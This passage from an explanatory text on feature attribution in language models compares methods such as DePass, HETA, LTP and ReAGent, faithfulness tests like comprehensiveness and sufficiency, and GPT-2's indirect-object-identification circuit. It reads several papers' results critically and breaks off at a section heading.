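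ALTI-Logit doesn't divide $o^l$ among the prompt tokens, although the small networks matter for these predictions. Ferrando and colleagues found a unit in one of them that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies". The score for "this" leaves out whatever the word contributes through that unit. The researchers recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool to use alongside others, not as a definitive explanation.

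*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the small networks' output as well. It runs the model with attention weights and unit activations fixed at their original values and tracks each token's share of every vector. The shares add up exactly to the logit. In an example about an artist who lives in Berlin, "capital" contributes 5.27 to the logit of "Germany" and "Berlin" 3.48. But "capital" might contribute nearly as much to "France", so contrasting the two countries would be more informative.

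The scores add up to the exact total, but the way each unit's output is divided among the tokens is a convention. If $a_m$ is the part of a unit's input that comes from token $m$, the token receives a fraction $e^{a_m}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$ of the unit's output. If $a_m$ is 2 for one of ten tokens and 0 for the rest, that token gets 45% of the output, and the other nine share 55% even though they contributed nothing to the unit's input.

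Fixing the attention weights can also understate the influence of words that determine where the model attends. Suppose a prompt mentions Anna and John and then uses "she", which leads the model to attend to "Anna" and copy that name. With attention fixed, most of the credit goes to "Anna", even though replacing "she" with "he" would change the answer.

Hong and colleagues tested DePass mainly on Llama and Qwen models. On Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass scored highest changed the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by attention or gradient methods, including Gradient SHAP. When they kept only each method's highest-scoring tokens, all the methods did about equally well.

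With open weights, attribution can also target a model's internal states. Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize untruthful states, used DePass to find the prompt tokens that contributed most to them, and masked those tokens. On one dataset, misleading text had reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking with DePass raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method. The earlier method did better on the other dataset with both Qwen models.

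### HETA and Layer-wise Target Propagation

HETA adds second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first derivatives change. Its score for token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the prediction, using attention weights and the sizes of the vectors they scale. $S_i$ summarizes the second derivatives for the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. Computing $I_i$ requires masking each token in turn, so HETA is partly a removal method and needs much more computation than a single backward pass. Its scores are never negative, so they don't distinguish tokens that make the target more likely from tokens that make it less likely.

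Pramanik and colleagues overstate the case for second derivatives. They argue that second derivatives remain informative where first derivatives vanish, which is true at the bottom of a curve like $x^2$ but not on a flat stretch, including the one in their own example, where both are zero. They also count it as a failure that integrated gradients gives zero along a path where the output is 0 throughout, but zero is the correct score because the output doesn't change between the baseline and the input.

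The HETA paper reports a score of 10.3 for HETA on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, compared with 2.05 for the next-best method. The score measures how much the output changes when important tokens are partly removed, and the test used Vafa and colleagues' prompts with distracting sentences. A second test joined an irrelevant story to a scientific passage containing the answer, and subtracted the story's share of the attribution from the passage's share. The shares add up to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for ReAGent. Those figures must be on a different scale from the one defined, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret. None of the four models tested was GPT-2.

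*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did include GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Its method, LTP, starts from the target token's vector $U_w$, passes it backward through the layers, and multiplies the result by each token's embedding. Gradient × input works similarly, but LTP changes the rules of the backward pass. For units in the small networks, it can replace the slope with the ratio of a unit's output to its input. In the flat example, the slope at 2 is zero but the ratio is 1/2, and multiplying that by the input of 2 recovers the full effect of 1. LTP also traces how words determine where the model attends, so it could give "she" some credit for the choice of "Anna".

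The test on GPT-2 Large used factual statements and two measures. The first is the probability of the correct token after zeroing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens. The second is its probability when only those tokens are left intact. Both are averaged over different numbers of these tokens, and the total score is the second minus the first.

| Method on GPT-2 Large | Top tokens zeroed (lower is better) | Only top tokens kept (higher is better) | Total |
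|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.58 | 23.81 | 18.23 |
| DePass | 8.11 | 21.16 | 13.05 |
| Attention, average | 8.80 | 20.87 | 12.07 |
| Attention, last layer | 8.95 | 20.05 | 11.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.29 | 18.34 | 10.05 |
| Random scores | 10.31 | 18.19 | 7.88 |
| Gradient × input | 8.72 | 16.30 | 7.57 |
| Gradient | 8.87 | 16.21 | 7.34 |

Gradient × input estimates the effect of setting an embedding to zero, which is what this test measures, but its total was slightly worse than random. Extrapolating from tiny changes evidently predicted the effect of removal poorly in this model. Raw attention did better than all three gradient methods, so the objections to it don't make gradients the better choice.

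LTP leads by a wide margin on GPT-2 Large, but Jantsch and colleagues ran each experiment once and didn't compare LTP with SHAP, LIME or the removal of single tokens. DePass had a higher total than LTP for factual statements on Qwen3-4B (20.50 against 15.83), and average attention did better than LTP for film reviews on Llama-2-7B (31.85 against 26.32). A gradient-based method also beat LTP on both datasets when the researchers scored GPT-2 Large's internal components instead of its prompt tokens.

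LTP's clearer advantage is speed. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, it took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B, while DePass took about an hour and a half. But LTP's scores don't add up to the logit because of how it approximates attention. And because it explains only the target's logit, it misses words that make the target more likely only by lowering the logits of other tokens.

These evaluations of HETA, LTP, ALTI-Logit and DePass come from each method's own developers, except for the GPT-2 Large result for DePass, which comes from a competing team.

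### Sensitivity, internal share or removal

Someone who plans to edit a prompt needs to know the effect of removing or replacing a word. SHAP and LIME estimate that effect by running GPT-2 on altered prompts. Saliency measures the effect of changes to a word's embedding that are too small to turn it into another word. ALTI-Logit and DePass split a logit into the contributions that produced it in a single run, and do not estimate what the model would have done if a word had been missing.

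A method that follows a network's internal computation can distinguish networks that SHAP scores identically. For example, two hypothetical networks might both raise the log odds of "Russian" by 2 if the prompt contains "Moscow", "Kremlin" or both. The first uses "Moscow" if it is present and "Kremlin" only if it isn't, while the second does the reverse. Their outputs are identical for every prompt, so when both words are present, SHAP gives each a score of 1 in both networks. A method that followed the computation could give all the credit to "Moscow" in the first network and to "Kremlin" in the second.

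*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists as an axiom that two networks with the same outputs should get the same scores. SHAP satisfies this axiom, but some older propagation methods don't. The axiom makes sense for a user who cares only about what the model does. It is a problem for a user who wants to know how GPT-2 arrived at a prediction, because it prevents the scores from showing any difference in how two such networks compute their outputs.

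In a long prompt, gradients or LTP can quickly produce a shortlist of words, and a few masked runs can then show whether removing those words changes the output. Checking whether an internal share is correct requires changing something inside the model, because masked runs would give the same result for both networks.

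## Tests of whether attributions are faithful

Researchers also use masked runs to compare attribution methods. They remove the words that each method scores highest and usually call a method more faithful if removing its words changes the output more. The result depends heavily on the test, so the same method can rank first in one published comparison and near the bottom in another.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

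*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is accurate.

They illustrate the difference with an invented system that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the colours never show what the model relied on, so better decisions aren't evidence of faithfulness.

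A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more harm than an obviously bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation looks reasonable, the judge will probably believe that it shows the model's reasoning, even when it doesn't.

They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model. Comparing an explanation with the words that *should* have mattered has a similar problem. If GPT-2 continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", a faithful explanation might highlight "cabinet", but a test based on English grammar would mark that explanation wrong.

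Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, since any explanation simplifies the model. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input than label it faithful or unfaithful in general.

### Removing or keeping the top words

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two most common measures in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let $R$ be the words with the highest attribution scores, $x$ the full input and $y$ the model's output. Then

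$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the program removes the top words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when it keeps only those words, so lower is better.

Both scores depend on how many words $R$ contains. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that scores can't be compared across datasets if the cut-off differs between them. The usual remedy is to average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This suits long documents better than GPT-2 prompts. In the 15-token unicorn prompt, for example, 1% and 5% are both less than one token.

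The two invented games from the section on Shapley values show another difficulty. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.5 with both words present and 0.1 with neither. "Hot" and "dog" work only together, while "Moscow" or "Kremlin" alone is enough. If $R$ contains one word of the pair, the results are:

| Words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
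| "hot", "dog" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Moscow", "Kremlin" | 0 | 0 |

The choice of word makes no difference, so every attribution method gets these same figures, which depend only on how the words in the prompt interact. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to the assumption in all removal tests that each part of the input contributes independently. The results are therefore useful only for comparing methods on the same prompts.

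The target also has to depend on the prompt. Amara and colleagues note that if no earlier word has much influence on the next token, any explanation can pass a faithfulness test and none will be informative.

### Soft removal

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that these measures ignore the size of the scores. Two methods that both pick "like" and "movie" as the top words of a review get the same result, even if one gives "like" a far higher score. Removing whole words also produces text unlike the model's training data.

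Their soft versions remove part of every token instead. If a token's score is $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program keeps each number in its embedding with probability $a$ to test sufficiency and $1-a$ to test comprehensiveness, and sets the rest to zero. In the smallest GPT-2, a token with a score of 0.75 would keep about 576 of its 768 numbers in the first test and about 192 in the second.

For generated text, Zhao and Shan measure how far this moves the whole next-token distribution, because the probability of one particular token often collapses to nearly zero under any masking. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common:

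$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Let $H_0$ be the distance between the original prediction and the prediction with all embeddings set to zero. The normalized soft measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

where NS stands for normalized sufficiency and NC for normalized comprehensiveness. If zeroing everything moves the prediction by 0.8, keeping tokens according to their scores moves it by 0.5, and removing them according to their scores moves it by 0.6, then Soft-NS is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and Soft-NC is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Higher is better for both.

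Zhao and Aletras tested the measures themselves on classifiers based on BERT and similar models. They counted how often each measure rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. The share was 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness and 52.9% for the soft version, and 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency and 46.2% for the soft version. Random choice would give 50%, apart from ties, so even the best of the four measures was barely better than chance. Poor attributions may partly explain these results, since the test assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random scores.

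The measures also ranked the methods differently. DeepLIFT, a propagation method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, ranked first of five methods by soft comprehensiveness but fourth by ordinary comprehensiveness.

### ReAGent on GPT-2

Zhao and Shan used the soft measures in an early comparison of attribution methods on GPT-2 and other generative models. Their own method, ReAGent, starts with random scores for the tokens before the target and then repeats three steps:

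1. Choose 30% of those tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's guesses.
2. Measure the fall in the target's probability, $\Delta p$.
3. On a logarithmic scale, raise the scores of the replaced tokens by $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ and lower the others by the same amount. Then rescale all scores to sum to 1.

If the probability falls by 0.4, each replaced token's score grows about 5.4 times relative to the others. Over many rounds, the scores of tokens that matter rise relative to the rest because the probability tends to fall when those tokens are replaced. The program stops when replacing the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens still leaves the target among the model's top three predictions. Zhao and Shan average three runs with different random seeds.

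They tested six models: GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), the larger GPT-J, and three sizes of Meta's OPT. Of the three datasets, LongRA consists of Vafa and colleagues' prompts with an irrelevant sentence inserted, TellMeWhy has short stories followed by a "why" question, and WikiBio has the opening sentences of Wikipedia biographies. They scored the prediction of one known word for LongRA and of every fifth generated token for the other two.

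The seven competing methods were LIME, Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input and three methods based on attention weights, including rollout, which traces attention back through all the layers. Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP were not among them. The tables give the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the score of random attributions, so zero means no better than random.

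| Soft-NC | Medium, LongRA | Medium, TellMeWhy | Medium, WikiBio | XL, LongRA | XL, TellMeWhy | XL, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 4.009 | 4.483 | 1.113 | 7.556 | 5.927 | 2.931 |
| LIME | 0.168 | 3.057 | 3.581 | 0.366 | 4.257 | 5.787 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.827 | 3.152 | 2.244 | 2.165 | 4.443 | 3.720 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.867 | 3.046 | 0.023 | 2.823 | 4.186 | 0.339 |
| Gradient × input | 1.793 | 3.300 | 0.725 | 2.640 | 4.529 | 0.752 |
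| Attention, average | −0.226 | 3.141 | 0.511 | 0.046 | 4.285 | 0.295 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.281 | −0.036 | −0.027 | 0.052 | 0.533 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.487 | 0.069 | 0.020 | −0.008 | 0.348 | 0.073 |

| Soft-NS | Medium, LongRA | Medium, TellMeWhy | Medium, WikiBio | XL, LongRA | XL, TellMeWhy | XL, WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 2.090 | 1.404 | 0.081 | 0.492 | 1.735 | 2.378 |
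| LIME | −0.404 | 0.670 | 0.865 | 0.131 | −0.041 | 1.477 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.266 | 1.293 | 0.411 | −0.513 | −0.011 | 3.437 |
| Gradient SHAP | −0.419 | 1.405 | 0.773 | −0.398 | −0.183 | 0.660 |
| Gradient × input | 0.145 | −0.062 | −0.320 | −0.648 | −0.256 | 0.363 |
| Attention, average | −0.137 | 0.530 | −0.275 | −0.034 | −0.099 | 1.479 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.098 | −0.054 | −0.477 | 0.170 | −0.093 | −0.091 |
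| Attention rollout | −0.125 | −0.070 | −0.035 | −0.080 | 0.015 | 0.083 |

Zhao and Shan conclude that ReAGent is consistently more faithful than the other methods. On the GPT-2 models, it came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons and was within 0.001 of first in an eighth. It never came first on WikiBio, where LIME had the best Soft-NC on both models. On LongRA, LIME was hardly better than random. ReAGent seems to do best when the prompt contains one clear clue to the target.

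Its lead also depends on its settings. Across seven tests of different settings on GPT-2 medium with LongRA, its Soft-NC ranged from 1.481 to 4.009. The main results use the highest of these values, and three of the seven are below Gradient SHAP's 1.867.

Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary also gave higher Soft-NC scores than RoBERTa's natural-sounding replacements on all six models, for example 8.173 against 5.105 on GPT-2 XL. But random replacement took about 4,400 rounds on GPT-2 XL, compared with about 240 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's clear advantage was speed.

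The scale of the numbers is also odd. If the logarithms are natural, 7.556 means that ReAGent's Soft-NC was about 1,900 times that of random scores. Since the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, masking by random scores must typically have moved GPT-2 XL's prediction by a distance of about 0.0005 or less. Such large leads partly reflect how little the random baseline removed. Shuffling each method's own scores among the tokens would be a better control, because it would change only the choice of tokens and keep the amount of masking and its concentration on a few tokens the same.

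### Comparing methods at equal retention

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify a related flaw in the soft measures. A method's scores determine how much of the prompt the test keeps or removes. If one method's scores average 0.1 and another's average 0.4, the sufficiency test keeps about 10% of the prompt for the first and 40% for the second. This gives the second method an advantage even if it ranks the words no better. It also has an advantage in the comprehensiveness test, which removes more of the prompt when scores are higher.

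They demonstrated this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept about 80 words on average, most gradient and attention methods kept 17 to 21, and Value Zeroing, which zeroes a token's internal vectors and measures the effect, kept only 8. Yet random scores came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132 against 0.089 for the third, so Soft-NS is clearly measuring something other than faithfulness.

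Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method scores two tokens 0.64 and 0.16, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.3. To compare them at $\pi=0.6$, the program takes the square roots of the first pair, which gives 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. The second pair already averages 0.6. Both methods now keep the same expected number of tokens, and each method's ranking of the tokens hasn't changed. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

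The paper also introduces an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. In each layer, it multiplies what attention adds from a token's position by the gradient of the target's logit and sets negative results to zero. It then sums the results over several layers. It uses the underlying similarities between positions, rescaled from 0 to 1, instead of the usual attention weights, which spreads the scores over more tokens.

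The next table gives their averages over three classification datasets, TellMeWhy and WikiBio.

| Method | Llama, Soft-NS | Mistral, Soft-NS | Llama, Soft-NC | Mistral, Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
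| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

No method dominates on sufficiency. Apart from ReAGent, the attribution methods score within 0.02 of one another on each model. Most of them beat random scores only when the program kept more than about half of the prompt. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

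Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but this is weak evidence in its favor. Its lead on Mistral is 0.003. Its lead on Llama depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, without which Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT all have higher averages. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

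ReAGent's poor result here doesn't overturn the 2024 ranking on GPT-2. Huang and Chan didn't test GPT-2, LIME or any version of SHAP. To save time, they limited ReAGent to 32 rounds. ReAGent starts from random scores and needed about 240 rounds on GPT-2, so after 32 its scores may still have been close to their random starting values. Huang and Chan's formulas keep or zero a token's whole vector, whereas Zhao and Aletras zero individual numbers within it.

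It isn't clear how much the bias affected the original results, or in which direction. ReAGent's scores sum to 1, so they average 0.028 for a 36-token prompt. If Zhao and Shan scaled every method's scores this way before masking, all methods removed the same amount, and differences in retention can't explain ReAGent's lead. If they used different scales, the lead could shrink or grow. The ranking can't be trusted or dismissed until someone reruns the comparison on GPT-2 at equal retention, with ReAGent's full number of rounds.

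### Averaging over every possible word

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, published a newer comparison that includes the smallest GPT-2. Their method scores prompt token $x_i$ by asking how much more likely the response $y$ is with that token than with the token unknown:

$$A_i=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_k B_i(k)\,p(y\mid x_{i\to k})}$$

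Here $x_{i\to k}$ is the prompt with vocabulary item $k$ in place of $x_i$, and $B_i(k)$ is the model's probability for $k$ at position $i$, given all the other prompt tokens. GPT-2 predicts only from left to right, so the method computes $B_i(k)$ with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $k$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens once $k$ is in place, then divides by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

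Vafa and colleagues considered this average impractical to compute when several words are missing. With one word missing at a time, it is possible but slow, because the 15-token unicorn prompt would need 753,855 runs of GPT-2.

The substitutes fit the rest of the prompt, so predictable words get low scores. Suppose a prompt about Anna contains "her", and the model gives "her" a 90% chance in that place and "his" a 10% chance. If the response has a probability of 0.4 after "her" and 0.04 after "his", the weighted average is 0.364 and the score is $\ln(0.4/0.364)$ = 0.09. Swapping "her" for "his" would give 2.30. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean the model ignored the word.

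Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with LIME, Gradient SHAP, gradient × input, removing single tokens, and ReAGent. They used seven prompts and six models, and generated responses with greedy decoding and with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. For top-p, they took the most frequent of 500 sampled responses. In both cases the response then stays fixed, so the decoding rule affects only which text the methods explain.

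The tests were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error in using attribution scores to predict how much random changes to the input alter the output. Shilpika and colleagues report that their method was better than or close to the others in most cases under both decoding rules. This doesn't establish a ranking, because there were only seven prompts, with one response per model and decoding rule, and "close" counted as a success.

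A single case from the same paper is more persuasive, because the researchers used the attribution to change the prompt and then ran the model again. Llama-3.2-1B had given a muddled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The method gave the second half of "Passage" a negative score, and the model's top substitute for it would have formed the word "Sentence". When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the answer became coherent.

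### Tests that favour their own kind of removal

A test favors an attribution method that scores words the same way the test does. Suppose a method replaces each word with an ellipsis and scores it by how much the target's probability falls. If the test replaces each method's top word with an ellipsis and measures the same fall, no other method can beat this one, because its top word is the one with the largest fall. If the test replaces several words at once, the method still has an advantage but can lose, because replacing one word at a time can miss the importance of words that substitute for each other, such as "Moscow" and "Kremlin".

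Huang and Chan acknowledge this for Value Zeroing, which they say should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests based on the change in probability. Infidelity similarly resembles the squared error that LIME minimizes when it fits its surrogate. Amara and colleagues add that removal tests favour words whose meaning is far from that of their replacements. In the vodka example, swapping "Russian" for "American" would make the word look much more important than swapping it for "Italian".

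This circularity doesn't explain ReAGent's results on GPT-2. ReAGent's scores come from RoBERTa's substitutes, while the soft measures set numbers in the embeddings to zero. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zero embeddings, so the test should have suited it better than ReAGent, yet ReAGent did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

It is reasonable for a user who plans to delete words to choose the method that best predicts the effect of deletion. The circularity becomes a problem when researchers treat the same result as evidence of how the model normally works, especially since the altered prompts may be out of distribution. Testing each method with several kinds of removal would help. If a method scores best only under the kind it uses itself, its advantage probably reflects how the model responds to that kind of removal.

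### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also test attributions by creating a case where the cause is known. They could invent a word, say "zorp", and train a classifier on film reviews in which every text containing "zorp" is labelled positive. If adding "zorp" to new negative reviews turns the model's answers positive, the model has learned to rely on the word. A faithful attribution should then give "zorp" the highest score.

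Bastings and colleagues developed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They compared many configurations of four popular attribution methods and found that some configurations previously dismissed as inferior sometimes uncovered shortcuts better than those considered superior. The test doesn't depend on whether people find an attribution convincing, and the researcher can confirm that the shortcut causes the model's predictions before running any attribution method.

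One could fine-tune GPT-2 on texts in which "zorp" is always followed later by "purple", then check whether an attribution method credits "zorp" for the prediction. The result would apply to the fine-tuned model and to one very strong cue, whereas ordinary predictions often depend weakly on many words. A method could find "zorp" every time and still divide the credit badly between "living", "in" and "a". Amara and colleagues point out that even when researchers know the decisive word, they don't know what scores the remaining words should have. Researchers also have to decide whether the decisive word must rank first or only score above some threshold. Planting two words that affect the prediction only when both are present would make a harder test.

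LongRA offers a weaker version of this test for GPT-2 as released, because each prompt has a known deciding word, such as "Japan" when the prompt asks for a capital. Vafa and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model made the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence, so the prediction didn't need it. Zhao and Shan took each method's top words on GPT-2 medium, using as many words as Vafa and colleagues' greedy search had needed for the same prompt:

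| Method | Selections with the deciding word | Selections with no word from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 66.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% |
| Attention, average | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 89.8% | 74.5% |
| Gradient × input | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% |

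ReAGent and average attention are nearly tied on this test. On Soft-NC, with the same model and dataset, ReAGent did best and average attention did slightly worse than random scores. The soft measures use the sizes of the scores for all tokens, while this test uses only the top few words. Average attention may rank the right words highly but still give them too small a share of the total. Neither result alone shows whether average attention is a good method for GPT-2.

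### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, and 84% said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. That is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often two methods disagree about the same prompt.

The LongRA results give a minimum rate of disagreement between attribution methods on GPT-2. Average attention selected the deciding word in 93.6% of prompts and rollout in 35.7%, so in at least 57.9% of prompts average attention selected it and rollout did not, even though both chose the same number of words. The same calculation gives at least 52.9% for Gradient SHAP and gradient × input. LongRA is a single artificial dataset, so these rates may not hold for ordinary prompts, but disagreement on GPT-2 is evidently common.

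Scores can conflict without any of them being wrong. Some conflict because the methods measure different things, as SHAP and the removal of single words do for "Moscow" and "Kremlin". Others conflict because they were computed with different baselines, as with the scores of "Russian" for "vodka".

This defense is weaker for rollout's LongRA results. If GPT-2 correctly names the capital of Japan and the prompt mentions Japan only once, an explanation that leaves out "Japan" has missed a word the prediction almost certainly depended on.

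To find out whether a disagreement involves an error, a user can first give both methods the same target, features and baseline, which often removes the conflict. If it doesn't, the user can use each method's scores to predict the target's value for a few new masked prompts, then check which predictions were closer to GPT-2's actual output. This works for LIME and for SHAP, whose scores add up to a predicted log-odds value. Attention weights and saliency don't predict such a value, so a user can only check whether removing the higher-ranked words has the larger effect.

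## Do attributions show how GPT-2 reasons?

Even scores that predict GPT-2's output on every new masked prompt can leave open how the model computed it. People who read attributions often run three claims together:

- **Effect:** changing this word changes the output.
- **Reliance:** on the full prompt, the model used this word to make its prediction.
- **Reasoning:** the model got from this word to its prediction by certain steps.

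SHAP and LIME estimate how much each word affects the output relative to a baseline. An effect is usually good evidence that GPT-2 relies on the word. Replacing "American" with "Russian" multiplies the odds of "vodka" by 83, which would be hard to explain if GPT-2 ignored the word. But a network could rely on "Moscow" and use "Kremlin" only when "Moscow" is missing. In a prompt with both words, removing "Moscow" would then change nothing, because the network would use "Kremlin" instead. Deleting a word can also change the output just by shifting the other words to new positions.

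Claims about reasoning need more than this, and a short argument suggests that SHAP and LIME can't supply it.

### The argument from equal outputs

1. SHAP and LIME use only the model's outputs on altered versions of the prompt.
2. Two models with the same outputs on those versions therefore get the same scores, whatever they compute inside.
3. How a model reasons is a matter of what it computes inside.
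4. So the scores can't identify how the model reasoned.

LIME, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP use only the model's outputs on different inputs. Gradient SHAP also uses derivatives, but those only describe how the output responds to the embeddings. Two networks that respond identically to all embeddings therefore get the same scores from each of these methods, even if their internal computations differ. Methods that trace the internal computation, such as ALTI-Logit, can give them different scores.

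Two models with equal outputs therefore get equal scores, as long as the target, features, baseline and random samples are the same. For an eight-token prompt, the models only need to agree on its 256 masked versions. Two real networks will hardly ever agree exactly, but nearly equal outputs give nearly equal Shapley values.

The claim that reasoning is internal is easier to dispute. We usually judge a student's reasoning by changing the problem and checking the new answers, without examining the student's brain. If the answers depend on the facts in the right way, we say the student reasoned from them. One could judge GPT-2 the same way, and then altered prompts would be the right evidence.

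This reply is a better defense of experiments on altered prompts than of attribution scores. "Hot" and "dog" affect the output in a different pattern from "Moscow" and "Kremlin", but all four words have the same Shapley value. The relevant pattern also includes outputs on prompts that masking never produces, such as the same story with the names in another order. Someone who accepts the reply should look at the individual outputs on many prompts instead of one averaged score per word.

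Feature attribution can still rule out some mechanisms. If replacing one occurrence of a name never changed the output, whatever else the prompt contained, GPT-2 couldn't be choosing its answer by noticing that the name appears twice. The masked runs used to compute a Shapley value can show this, but a value of zero isn't enough by itself, because positive and negative shifts can cancel. How much this helps depends on how many possible mechanisms remain. For one task, researchers can compare the attributions with a detailed account of GPT-2's internal computation.

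### How GPT-2 chooses "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 performs indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the recipient. Across 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates and 100 first names, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

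Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured a lower accuracy, 79.7%, presumably because "Mary" had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 49%.

A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 does roughly this with a circuit of 26 attention heads. The model has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 attention steps. The heads in a step work in parallel, each with its own attention weights.

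| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
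| Name mover | 3 | Last "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last "to" | Names, in varying patterns | Replace the name movers if those are switched off |

The second "John" is the first position where GPT-2 can detect the repetition. The duplicate-token heads find the earlier "John" directly. The induction heads find the word after it, "went", using the record that the previous-token heads left there. In other texts, induction heads help GPT-2 continue a repeated phrase, but here their output points to the first "John".

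At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect this information from the second "John" (the S stands for the subject of the sentence). They pass it to the name movers, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep GPT-2 from being too confident when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid ("John") and one for the position to avoid (where "John" first appeared).

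### Evidence for the circuit

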